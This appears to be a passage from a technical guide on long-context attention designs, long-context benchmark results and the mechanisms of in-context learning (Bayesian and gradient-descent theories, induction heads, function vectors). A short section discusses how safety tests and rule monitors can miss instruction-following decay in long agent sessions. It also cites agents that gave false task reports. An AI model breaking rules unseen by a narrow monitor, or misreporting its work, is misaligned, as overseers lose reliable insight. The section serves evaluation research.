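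| Open model | Year | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 2025 | Full attention alternating with a 128-token sliding window |
| MiniMax-01 | 2025 | One full layer after every seven linear layers |
| MiniMax-M2 | 2025 | Full |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2026 | Sparse |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Selection from merged entries alternating with heavier merging, plus sliding windows |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 2026 | 36 linear layers and 12 sparse layers |
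| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2026 | 34 linear layers and 11 sparse layers |

The last two models use sparse attention where earlier hybrids used full attention. According to the Qwen team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), their model began training with full attention in every fourth layer and switched those layers to sparse attention in a later stage of pretraining. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) gives the limit for each of these layers as 2,048 positions.

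All of these models have open weights. The leading closed laboratories disclose little about how attention works in their products. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, an online collection of design diagrams, covered 102 models in September 2026, but none from the GPT-5, GPT-6, Claude or Gemini series. Outsiders have to test those chatbots to find out how well they use a long text.

### How accuracy changes with length

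In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that language models used information near the beginning or end of a long context better than information in the middle. The effect still appears in newer models. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that can only choose among given answers. The test hid a relevant sentence in 4,000 to 16,000 tokens of other text, and all three models did worst when the sentence was near the middle.

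Chatbots now recall simple facts from their context very well, up to a certain length. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found that five models answered 98 to 100 percent of recall questions correctly with up to 64,000 tokens of context, whatever the prompt's format. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku's accuracy ranged from 38 to 87 percent depending on the format. Claude Sonnet 5 has a larger context window and was less sensitive to format, but its accuracy with the best and worst formats still differed by 12 percentage points at 256,000 tokens and 20 points at 512,000.

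*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of abilities in 26 models, with texts of 8,000 to one million tokens. The models' overall scores for all lengths up to a million tokens were on average 24 percent lower than their scores for lengths up to 128,000. The drop was 8.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5 percent for GLM-4.7, so a model's rank at moderate lengths was a poor guide to its rank at a million tokens.

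The losses also varied between tasks within a single model. GPT-5.2's score for finding information in a text fell from 88 to 47 when the longest texts were included, yet it still scored 98 on learning a classification task from examples in the prompt. A tester who measured only one of these abilities would misjudge the other.

Each score combines short and long texts, so it understates how far accuracy drops at the longest lengths. The researchers also cut out the middle of any text too long for a model's window, so some of the drop in accuracy comes from missing text rather than poor use of the text the model received.

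Some newer models seem steadier as the text gets longer. *GraphNIAH* (2026) had two models reason about real-world networks, such as which items connect to which, in contexts of 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6-Luna stayed between 38 and 44 percent. Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 71 to 60 percent, but the test was small enough that this drop could be due to chance. Both models scored well below 100 percent even at the shortest length, and tasks can be hard for reasons other than length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens but made them harder in other ways, and leading models' scores fell sharply.

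Longer contexts can also lead a model to invent answers. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026), who works for the company Kamiwaza AI, generated documents from a database so that every correct answer was known in advance. Some questions were about people and things that appeared in none of the documents. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best of 35 open models made up answers to 1.19 percent of these questions. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could handle the length made up answers more than 10 percent of the time. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the exact rates may be out of date.

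### Instructions in long sessions

Safety tests often consist of a short prompt and a single reply, while an agent may work through hundreds of pages before it reaches a risky decision. A model that behaves well in the short test may not behave well in the longer task. *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes agents that made mistakes rarely seen in short contexts. One had instructions to record its results in an existing file without changing the column names, but it never opened the file and used different names. Another read a list of 100 products, wrongly concluded that it had seen the whole catalogue, and reported that no suitable product existed.

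A chatbot can stop following an instruction long before the instruction leaves its context window. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) describes a routine software-debugging session in which the model had to include an incident number in every reply and avoid bullet points. By the thirteenth turn, Mistral Large 3 included the number in every reply but used bullet points in 63 percent of them, although nobody had tried to talk it out of the rule against them. The context averaged about 12,600 tokens at the fifth turn, roughly a tenth of what fits in gpt-oss's window. Two other models also became worse at avoiding bullet points, while Gemma 4 31B avoided them throughout.

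Many safety rules are bans of this kind, such as bans on revealing certain data or deleting files. In the debugging session, a monitor that checked only for the incident number would have reported perfect compliance.

Where an instruction appears also affects whether a model follows it. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), models followed an instruction 26 percent of the time when it appeared in a tool's description and 65 percent of the time when the prompt repeated it. What the instruction asked for accounted for about four times as much of the variation in compliance as where it appeared. Moving an instruction to a better position may therefore improve compliance without making it reliable.

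Testers can look for these problems by running the same test after different amounts of ordinary work, with the rule in different places. They should check whether the model follows the rule as well as whether it can repeat it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) treats these as separate abilities, because in a long conversation a model may state a rule correctly and still break it.

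## What is in-context learning, and does the model learn anything from a prompt?

In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task because of what its context contains, while its weights stay the same. A user who pastes two finished table rows into a chat and asks for ten more in the same style is relying on it. Researchers usually study it with few-shot prompts, which contain several worked examples of a task, called demonstrations, followed by a new case for the model to complete.

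### A few-shot prompt

Brown and colleagues invented some tasks to test GPT-3 on things it was unlikely to have met in pretraining. In one of them, the model had to remove stray symbols and spaces from a word. A prompt with two demonstrations looks like this:

```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
m/o!u n.t a/i.n = mountain
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
r e!c.i p r o.c a/l =
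```

The right continuation is "reciprocal". GPT-3 solved 8.3 percent of these puzzles with only the instruction, 45.4 percent with one demonstration, and 67.2 percent with 100 demonstrations.

The older way to adapt a model to a task is fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands or even hundreds of thousands of examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new model can do the task without any examples in its prompt. In 2020 it usually gave better results than few-shot prompts, but each task needed its own dataset, and the model could pick up accidental patterns in that dataset. A few-shot prompt needs far fewer examples, but its effect lasts only while those examples are in the context.

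The gain from demonstrations varied greatly between tasks. These are GPT-3's scores from 2020, in percent correct except for CoQA, whose F1 score gives partial credit to answers that share words with the correct one:

| Task | No demonstrations | One | Several |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions, answered from memory) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| CoQA (a series of questions about a passage) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
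| WebQuestions (factual questions, answered from memory) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In TriviaQA the demonstrations are other trivia questions with their answers, so they could hardly supply the missing facts. They must have helped GPT-3 use facts already in its weights. Demonstrations nearly tripled the score on WebQuestions, perhaps because the style of its questions and answers was unfamiliar to the model. On LAMBADA a single demonstration lowered the score, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the model needed several to recognise the fill-in-the-blank format. Reversing a word is simple for a person, but GPT-3 failed to do it even with 100 demonstrations.

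### Two measures with one name

Researchers use "in-context learning" for two measurements. The first, few-shot accuracy, is the share of new cases that a model gets right after reading demonstrations, usually compared with its accuracy without them. The second, token-loss difference, is how much lower the model's loss is on tokens late in a text than on tokens early in it, and it can be measured on ordinary text without demonstrations.

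Suppose a model reads thousands of news articles, and its average loss is 2.9 nats at the 50th token and 2.5 nats at the 500th (invented figures). The token-loss difference is then 0.4 nats, so the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. By the 500th token, the context includes the names of the people involved, the topic and some of the writer's style, which all help the model predict the next token. When Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fell behind transformers on later tokens, their comparison was closer to this kind of measurement than to a few-shot test.

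A model can do well on the token-loss difference and poorly on few-shot accuracy, or the reverse. Repeating names that have already appeared lowers the loss late in an article, but it doesn't help a model sort film reviews into two groups from 16 examples. Few-shot tasks are also rare in ordinary text, so skill at them barely affects the average loss. Two teams can therefore report different causes of in-context learning and both be right about what they measured. This is partly why researchers have disagreed about which attention heads are responsible for in-context learning, since some switched heads off and checked the token-loss difference while others checked few-shot accuracy.

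### Recognising a task or learning a new one

GPT-3's few-shot scores have two possible explanations. The demonstrations may only help the model recognise a task it learned in pretraining, or the model may learn a new rule from them. Brown and colleagues could not decide between these, and suggested that the answer varies from task to task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate German during pretraining, because a few sentence pairs contain too little of the language to learn it from. But when a prompt defined the invented verb "to screeg" as swinging a sword at something, GPT-3 wrote a sentence about two people who "screeghed at each other for several minutes". It could not have known the word's meaning beforehand, although it knew a great deal about how English verbs work.

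Whether a model can learn from a prompt affects how completely it can be tested for safety. If a prompt can only bring out tasks from pretraining, thorough testing could in principle list everything the model can do. But if a prompt can teach a new rule, testing could not list everything, because the model's abilities would also depend on documents that have not been written yet.

### Random labels

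To test whether models learn from demonstrations, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 examples of a task, such as reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", but chose each label at random. They used 26 datasets and six models, the largest of which was GPT-3. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points compared with correct labels. The models still did much better with randomly labelled demonstrations than with none.

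Other features of the demonstrations mattered more. When the researchers replaced the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere, most scores fell by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models had to predict the label directly. When the researchers removed either the texts or the labels, so that the prompt no longer consisted of pairs, the models did about as well as with no demonstrations. The models were evidently using the demonstrations to identify the kind of text, the possible answers and the format to follow.

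Min and colleagues concluded that their models learned new tasks from the prompt only in a broad sense of "learn" that includes adapting to the type of text, the possible answers and the format. The models did not pick up the connection between inputs and labels from the prompt.

But random labels contain no rule, so ignoring them is sensible. The experiment shows that models can rely on what they learned in training, but not whether they would follow a consistent rule that conflicts with it. The averages also hide exceptions. On a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

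### Flipped and invented labels

Flipped labels follow a consistent rule, since every positive review in the prompt is labelled "negative" and every negative review is labelled "positive". A model that follows the demonstrations will call a new positive review "negative". If researchers mark its answers by the ordinary meaning of the words, a low score is a sign of learning, and a score well below 50 percent means the prompt has overridden the model's earlier knowledge.

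*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reports this test on five families of models, with 16 demonstrations for each label. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3 percent with normal labels and 22.5 percent with flipped ones, so it followed the reversed rule in more than three quarters of cases. Small models hardly changed their answers. GPT-3's accuracy with flipped labels did not fall clearly below 50 percent at any size, which helps to explain why Min and colleagues saw so little effect from wrong labels.

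The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which are unrelated to the task, so the model had to infer from the demonstrations which label goes with which kind of text. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM performed at chance level with 8 billion and 62 billion weights but well above it with 540 billion.

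Post-training had a mixed effect. Google's Flan-PaLM models, which are PaLM models trained further on instructions, were better than the originals at learning "foo" and "bar" but worse at following flipped labels. None of them fell clearly below 50 percent, whereas the original PaLM went down to 31 percent. The Flan-PaLM models seem to rely on what the label words usually mean, a tendency that other training can weaken. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that models trained further on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels became much better at following flipped labels, although the additional training had not included any.

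A recent experiment measures how strongly the demonstrations and the words' meanings each affect an answer. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave base models prompts with 12 demonstrations and compared the probabilities of the two possible labels. In one prompt the labels had their natural meanings, and in another the researchers exchanged them. For Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, the results were roughly as follows:

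- With natural labels, the label that fitted the demonstrations was 5.4 nats ahead, or about 220 times as probable as the other one.
- With exchanged labels, the label that fitted the demonstrations was only 0.35 nats ahead, or about 1.4 times as probable.

In the first prompt, the demonstrations and the meanings favour the same label, so their effects add up. In the second, where the labels are flipped, they favour opposite labels and their effects almost cancel out. Half the sum of the two results gives the effect of the demonstrations, about 2.9 nats, and half the difference gives the effect of meaning, about 2.5 nats, so the model is using both.

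In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, the two effects were about equal, so when the labels were flipped, both labels were about equally probable. In the 8-billion-weight model, the demonstrations had the clearly larger effect, and the label that fitted them was nearly three times as probable as the other. The change was gradual across four model sizes. Post-training made both effects about 2.5 times as strong in the 4-billion-weight model and kept them in the same proportion, so the pattern that Wei and colleagues saw in Flan-PaLM does not hold for all post-training.

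Studies disagree about whether small models can learn flipped labels from a prompt. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that they cannot. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model learned flipped tasks from its context, including models with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights. Some of these were Mamba models, which use a fixed-size memory instead of self-attention, so in-context learning evidently does not require self-attention. However, models with self-attention gained the most from additional demonstrations.

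Following the demonstrations can also badly mislead a model. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested six models with up to 8 billion weights on prompts in which all the demonstrations had the same label. The models kept giving that label, and their accuracy fell to 12 percent or less. When the labels were instead a mixture of nonsense words such as "vex" and "orb", the models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on those words and almost none on a real answer such as "dog". Random labels are fairly harmless when they come from the right set of answers, but labels from the wrong set can prevent a model from using what it knows.

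### Learning from an invented manual

The rule for sorting sentences into two groups is very simple. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models of the time on much more demanding material. Experts wrote or adapted 500 documents whose content the models were unlikely to have seen in pretraining, such as the laws of a fictional country, a new programming language, or altered scientific definitions. They set 1,899 tasks that depended on these documents.

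The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent of the tasks, and the average was 17.2 percent. In a check without the documents, the success rate was below 1 percent. So the models were acquiring something new from the context and using it, although they failed most of the tasks.

The low scores are partly due to strict marking. A task had 16.6 criteria on average, and missing one was enough to fail it. A model that met each criterion 92 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about a quarter of such tasks. In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery using a command that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command because the manual did not include it. But its alternative plan left out the required request for airspace, and it met only two of the four criteria.

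The documents and tasks together averaged about 10,400 tokens, far less than these models' context windows could hold, so lack of space rarely caused the failures. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the document in more than half of its failures and misapplied something in more than half, and many answers did both. It did worst on tasks that required it to discover a law from data or work within a simulated environment, solving 18.1 percent of them.

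GPT-5.2 solved 18.1 percent of all the tasks. The same model scored 98 in Huang and colleagues' test of learning a classification from examples, so success with simple demonstrations is weak evidence that a model can learn a complicated set of rules. These scores are for models from late 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger ones since.

### Small transformers and made-up rules

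Researchers can rarely be certain that a task was absent from a large language model's pretraining data, but they can be if they train a small transformer themselves on made-up data.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) used Markov chains, which are random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. In a simple weather chain, sun might follow sun 90 percent of the time, and rain might follow rain 60 percent of the time. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed collection of ten-state chains, without indicating which chain each sequence came from.

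A network can predict such a sequence in two ways. It can store the training chains in its weights and use the start of the sequence to identify which one produced it. Or it can count how often each state has followed the current one in this sequence, and predict from those counts. The first method needs less text, but only the second works for new chains.

The network's method depended on how many chains the researchers included. With few chains, it learned to identify them and failed on new ones. With many, it learned to count and could predict new ones. With an intermediate number, it learned to count first, then lost the ability as further training led it to memorise the collection.

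Both explanations of GPT-3's results therefore describe something transformers can do. A chatbot has far more varied training data and far more layers than these networks, so the exact thresholds do not apply to it. But it may well recognise common tasks such as translation and work out the rule for rare ones from the prompt. A tester who sees it succeed on a common task learns little about how it would handle a rare one.

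### In-context learning as inference about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that a model responds to a few-shot prompt by inferring what the examples have in common and continuing the text to match. In their theory, the model learns this kind of inference during pretraining. Sentences in a document usually have something in common, so a model predicts the next token better if it can infer what kind of document it is reading, such as a biography or a recipe.

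One of their prompts contains the statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most probable continuation was "Polish". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are only two possible tasks, giving a person's nationality and giving their occupation. Suppose also that in the training text, occupations follow a name and "was" four times as often as nationalities do. The odds then start at 4 to 1 against nationality.

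Suppose the word "German" is 100 times as likely if the task is nationality as if it is occupation. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by 100, which makes them 25 to 1 in favour of nationality. If "Indian" is just as informative, the odds rise to 2,500 to 1. The model's prediction is an average of the predictions for the two tasks, weighted by how probable each task now is, so after two examples it is almost entirely a prediction of Curie's nationality.

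The examples don't teach the model that Curie was Polish or what a nationality is. This fits the trivia results and helps explain the random-label results, because the texts, the set of labels and the format all help identify the task even when the texts are paired with the wrong labels. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, longer examples reduce errors because the inputs themselves contain information about the task.

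A few-shot prompt is an odd document because it may jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name, which a real biography wouldn't do. The researchers proved that a model can still infer the task if each example gives more information about it than these jumps obscure. They then trained small networks on artificial documents, each generated by a hidden rule. Both transformers and LSTMs showed in-context learning, and this ability depended on the hidden rules in the training documents. Larger networks were better at it even when their pretraining loss was the same as that of smaller ones.

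The proof assumes that the task in the prompt is among those that generated the training documents. The theory therefore explains how a model recognises a familiar task, but it has difficulty explaining flipped or invented labels. One reply is to widen the set of tasks. A model trained on many glossaries, codes and games may have learned the general task of using whatever names a text introduces. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, also describes work in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor on kinds of functions that were absent from pretraining. However, the theory rules out less as the set of tasks grows.

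*In-Context Fixation* argues that its nonsense labels are evidence against the Bayesian view because a Bayesian learner should treat them as uninformative. This argument is convincing only if the learner considers nothing but real classification tasks. If every answer so far has been a nonsense word from a short list, another word from that list is a reasonable prediction. Similarly, sixteen identical labels fit the rule "always give this label" very well.

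*AutoElicit* (2024) summarises a more technical objection that is harder to answer in this way. Suppose a model sees the results of some coin tosses and gives heads a 60 percent chance on the next one. If it draws the next result from its own prediction and adds it to the prompt, it gains no information about the coin. Its prediction may rise to 62 percent after heads and fall to 57 percent after tails, but the average must stay at 60 percent (0.6 × 62 + 0.4 × 57 = 60). Bayesian learners have this property, called the martingale property, whenever the order of the data doesn't matter. Researchers found in 2024 that language models violate it, so at best they approximate Bayesian inference.

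### In-context learning as a step of training

The other leading theory is that a network may compute its answer by doing the equivalent of gradient descent, the usual training method, which changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attention layer can produce the same prediction as one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, without changing its own weights.

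Suppose the hidden rule is "multiply by 2" and the prompt contains two examples, 1 gives 2 and 2 gives 4. A learner looks for a number *w* such that *w* times the input gives the output, starting from *w* = 0. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a formula for the first step from there. The learner multiplies each input by its output, adds the results, and multiplies the total by the learning rate, which sets the step size. Here the total is 1×2 + 2×4 = 10. With a learning rate of 0.2, *w* becomes 2, so the prediction for a new input of 3 is 6.

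An attention head can reach the same number without calculating *w*. Let the inputs 1 and 2 be the keys, the outputs 2 and 4 the values, and the new input 3 the query. The match scores are 3×1 = 3 and 3×2 = 6. If the head skips the softmax and uses these scores as weights, it gets 3×2 + 6×4 = 30. Multiplying this by 0.2, a factor that the head's learned parameters can supply, gives 6.

The learning rate of 0.2 happens to be exactly right for these two examples. With other inputs, a single step would usually move the prediction closer to the right answer but not all the way, and later layers could perform more steps.

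The researchers then checked whether training leads to this solution. They trained a single layer of this kind on a stream of random rules, none of which appeared twice. Each prompt had ten examples, and each input was ten numbers. The trained layer made nearly the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, including for inputs outside the range used in training, and its weights matched those they had worked out by hand. Networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct the direction of each step.

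Von Oswald and colleagues say that such a transformer becomes a "mesa-optimizer", a term from AI safety for a trained system that itself searches for good solutions. Safety researchers worry about mesa-optimizers whose aims differ from what their developers intended. The transformer here optimises a fit to the numbers in its prompt, and the experiment gives no evidence of any longer-term aim.

Akyürek and colleagues developed a similar theory at the same time. According to von Oswald and colleagues, Akyürek's group designed weights that let several layers together carry out one step of gradient descent, and showed that trained transformers predict about as well as models trained by gradient descent. This doesn't establish whether the trained transformers use the designed method, because different calculations can give equally good predictions.

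The main difficulty is how much these networks differ from a chatbot. The exact match requires attention without softmax, the tasks are numerical, and the researchers trained the networks specifically to learn from examples. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. In language models with 3 to 4 billion weights, Gao and Gao found that certain heads compare the type of the new sentence with the types of the earlier ones, then copy the labels of those that match. This looks more like a lookup. One could call it a gradient step too, because it is also a weighted sum over examples, but then the theory would cover almost anything attention does with demonstrations.

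### Where the two theories agree

The two theories are compatible because the Bayesian theory describes which prediction a model should make, given its training and the prompt, while the gradient theory describes a calculation that could produce that prediction.

Bayesian inference and gradient descent can give the same answer in the "multiply by 2" example. A learner that fully trusted the examples would divide the total of 10 by 5 and estimate *w* as 2. Under standard assumptions, a Bayesian learner that expects *w* to be near zero and regards the examples as slightly unreliable divides by 6 instead and estimates *w* as 1.67. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/6 also gives 1.67. In this case, a smaller step has the same effect as a stronger prior expectation that *w* is near zero.

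In both theories, the weights stay fixed, the examples change the prediction, and pretraining determines by how much. Pretraining supplies the initial odds for each task in one theory, and the starting point and step size in the other. A model that acquires a new rule from a prompt is therefore still using a procedure it learned during pretraining.

The Markov chain experiments also connect recognising a task with learning one. Gibson and colleagues compared their networks with two kinds of Bayesian predictor. The first is given the list of chains used in training and infers which one produced the sequence. The second is given only the researchers' method for generating chains and estimates a new chain from the sequence. Both infer a rule from the context, but the second considers a much wider range of rules.

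## Which parts of the network carry out in-context learning?

Researchers looking for the parts of a transformer that learn a pattern or task from the context have concentrated on attention heads, because only self-attention can carry information from the demonstrations to the position where the model predicts its answer. The main candidates are induction heads, which continue sequences that occurred earlier in the text, and function-vector heads, which carry a compact description of the task that the demonstrations show. In 2022 the leading account attributed most in-context learning to induction heads. Later experiments suggest that few-shot performance depends mainly on function-vector heads, at least in models with more than about a billion weights.

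### How an induction head works

The first Harry Potter novel begins with "Mr and Mrs Dursley". When "Mrs" appears again, a reader expects "Dursley" to follow, and a transformer with only two layers of attention can make the same prediction. Elhage and colleagues traced this ability to two attention heads, one in each layer.

Take the shortened text "Mr and Mrs Dursley were proud. Mrs", and treat "Dursley" as a single token, although real models split it into several. The two heads work in four steps:

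1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the token just before. It copies that token's identity into the residual stream, so the position of "Dursley" now also carries the mark "comes after Mrs".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from these marks instead of from the tokens themselves.
3. At the second "Mrs", the head's query is in effect a search for something that comes after "Mrs". It matches the key of "Dursley".
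4. The value at that position contains the identity of "Dursley". The head copies it to the second "Mrs", where it raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

Suppose the match gets a scaled score of 5 and the other seven tokens get 0. Since *e* to the power of 5 is about 148, softmax gives "Dursley" 148 / (148 + 7), or about 95 percent of the weight. Suppose also that without this head, the network would give "Dursley" a 2 percent chance of coming next. If the head's output adds 5 to the score for "Dursley", that chance rises to about 75 percent.

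A single layer of ordinary attention can't do this. In the first layer, the key of "Dursley" depends only on that token and its position, so it contains nothing about "Mrs". A head could attend to the earlier "Mrs" instead, but because of the mask, the vector at that position contains no information about the next word. One-layer models use a cruder method, in which heads raise the probability of earlier tokens that could plausibly follow the current one, regardless of what actually followed it before.

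The circuit compares tokens and doesn't rely on a stored list of names, so it also works for names that never appeared in training. Elhage and colleagues tested it on a random series of tokens repeated three times, unlike normal text, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. If the current token has not occurred before, an induction head attends mainly to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing to the prediction.

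The same rule causes errors when a pattern changes. The novel's first "Mrs Potter" comes after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley". In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) compared a model's predictions before and after its induction heads formed. Afterwards, the model was much better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter", because it put too much probability on "Dursley". In the example above, if "Potter" had also started at 2 percent, the induction head would have cut its probability to 0.5 percent, and the loss on that token would have risen from 3.9 to 5.3 nats.

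Induction still lowers the average loss, because ordinary text often repeats itself. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) found that 31.7 percent of tokens in the training text it analysed completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context.

Some models build the circuit differently. In GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, Olsson and colleagues saw signs that one head finds the earlier "Mrs" and copies its position, and a later head then attends to the position after it. They therefore define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output must make that token more probable.

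### The case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th token and the 500th. They studied 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion weights, and ran more than 50,000 ablations. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed during the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning, by this measure, improved sharply.

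Two changes can happen together without one causing the other, so the researchers also altered the architecture. An ordinary one-layer model has no induction heads, and its predictions improve little over the course of a text. In the altered version, each key is a blend of the current token's key and the previous token's key, in a proportion the head learns during training. The key of "Dursley" can therefore include information about "Mrs" without an earlier layer. With this change, the one-layer model became able to learn in context, and a two-layer model did so earlier in training than usual.

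The experiment shows that induction alone can produce a large gain on this measure. Larger models have many more heads and more ways to combine them, so other mechanisms may produce part of the same gain in those models.

Ablation tests the contribution of particular heads more directly. Researchers switch off a head, run the same texts through the network, and check what gets worse. They may set the head's output to zero or replace it with its average over many texts. Using the average disturbs the later layers less. In small attention-only models, switching off the induction heads removed almost all of the token-loss difference.

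Ablation can also mislead. If two heads do the same job, switching off either one may change little, so both will look unimportant. In models with feed-forward layers, a head may matter because of what those layers do with its output, which makes the size of the effect harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and relied on correlations and examples instead.

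One head in the 13-billion-weight model passed the repetition test for an induction head and also helped with translation between English, French and German. It attended to the word in the other language that should come next, even where the word order differed. Another head handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number shows whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colons, this head gave about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines of the correct category, even though the words were often different. The label-copying heads that Gao and Gao found in newer language models seem to work in much the same way.

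Olsson and colleagues graded the strength of their own case:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

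"Causal" means that the researchers changed something and saw the effect. For the large models, they knew mainly that induction heads had formed as the token-loss difference rose. Another mechanism could have formed at the same time and produced much of the in-context learning.

### Function vectors

Copying tokens can't explain every few-shot answer. In an example from Şahin and colleagues, the prompt pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, and the model then has to complete the pair for Egypt. The right answer, "Cairo", isn't in the prompt.

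Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry information about the task itself. For the task of giving a word's opposite, the method works as follows:

1. The researchers give the model many prompts with correct demonstrations, such as "big" followed by "small". They record each head's average output at the last token.
2. They shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, so the prompts no longer show a consistent rule and the model does worse.
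3. They run the shuffled prompts again but replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. They measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.
4. They repeat this for every head and for many tasks, and select the heads with the largest effects.
5. They add up the selected heads' average outputs for the task. The sum is that task's function vector.

In a hypothetical case where the probability of the right answer rises from 10 percent on a shuffled prompt to 18 percent after the replacement, the head scores 8 points. Only a few heads have much effect. Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights.

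To test a function vector, they gave the model a single word with no demonstrations and no instruction. They added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. Researchers call this kind of intervention activation steering. Averaged over six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and translation into French, the results were as follows:

| Model | No demonstrations | No demonstrations, function vector added |
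|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The tests included only words for which the model succeeded with ten demonstrations, so the scores measure how much of the demonstrations' effect one vector can reproduce. A simpler vector, the average of the full residual stream at the same point, brought GPT-J to only 9.5 percent, so selecting the right heads evidently matters.

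Function vectors also work inside ordinary sentences. When GPT-J had to say what a word means, it gave the word's opposite 1.5 percent of the time. Adding the vector for opposites raised this to 55.2 percent. Adding a vector late in the network has little effect, which suggests that the vector triggers a procedure in the later layers rather than performing the task itself.

The vector for translation into French contains a few thousand numbers, far too few to store a French dictionary, so the vocabulary must come from the model's weights. This fits the idea that demonstrations often help a model identify a task it learned in training.

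### Which heads do few-shot prompts depend on?

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored every head for induction on repeated random tokens and for its contribution to function vectors, then took the top 2 percent on each score. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five.

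The two scores are still related. In most models, function-vector heads scored higher on induction than about 90 to 95 percent of all heads, and induction heads scored similarly high on function vectors. Anyone who switched off the strongest induction heads would therefore also have switched off some function-vector heads, and might have attributed their effect to induction.

Yin and Steinhardt solved this problem by leaving on the heads that belonged to both groups. When they switched off induction heads, they left the top 2 percent of function-vector heads running, and they left the top induction heads running when they switched off function-vector heads. They then measured accuracy, with ten demonstrations each, on 19 tasks they had not used to select the heads.

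In models with more than a billion weights, switching off induction heads in this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as switching off random heads. Switching off function-vector heads reduced it much more, and the gap widened as models got larger. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects, so experiments on very small models could easily have led to a different conclusion.

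Function vectors were weaker in some models than in others. All heads in Llama 2 7B had fairly low function-vector scores. In one of the Pythia models, a family of open models that researchers often use for such experiments, adding function vectors did not restore accuracy on shuffled prompts. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that differences in architecture are the cause, but have not confirmed it.

### Why the measure matters

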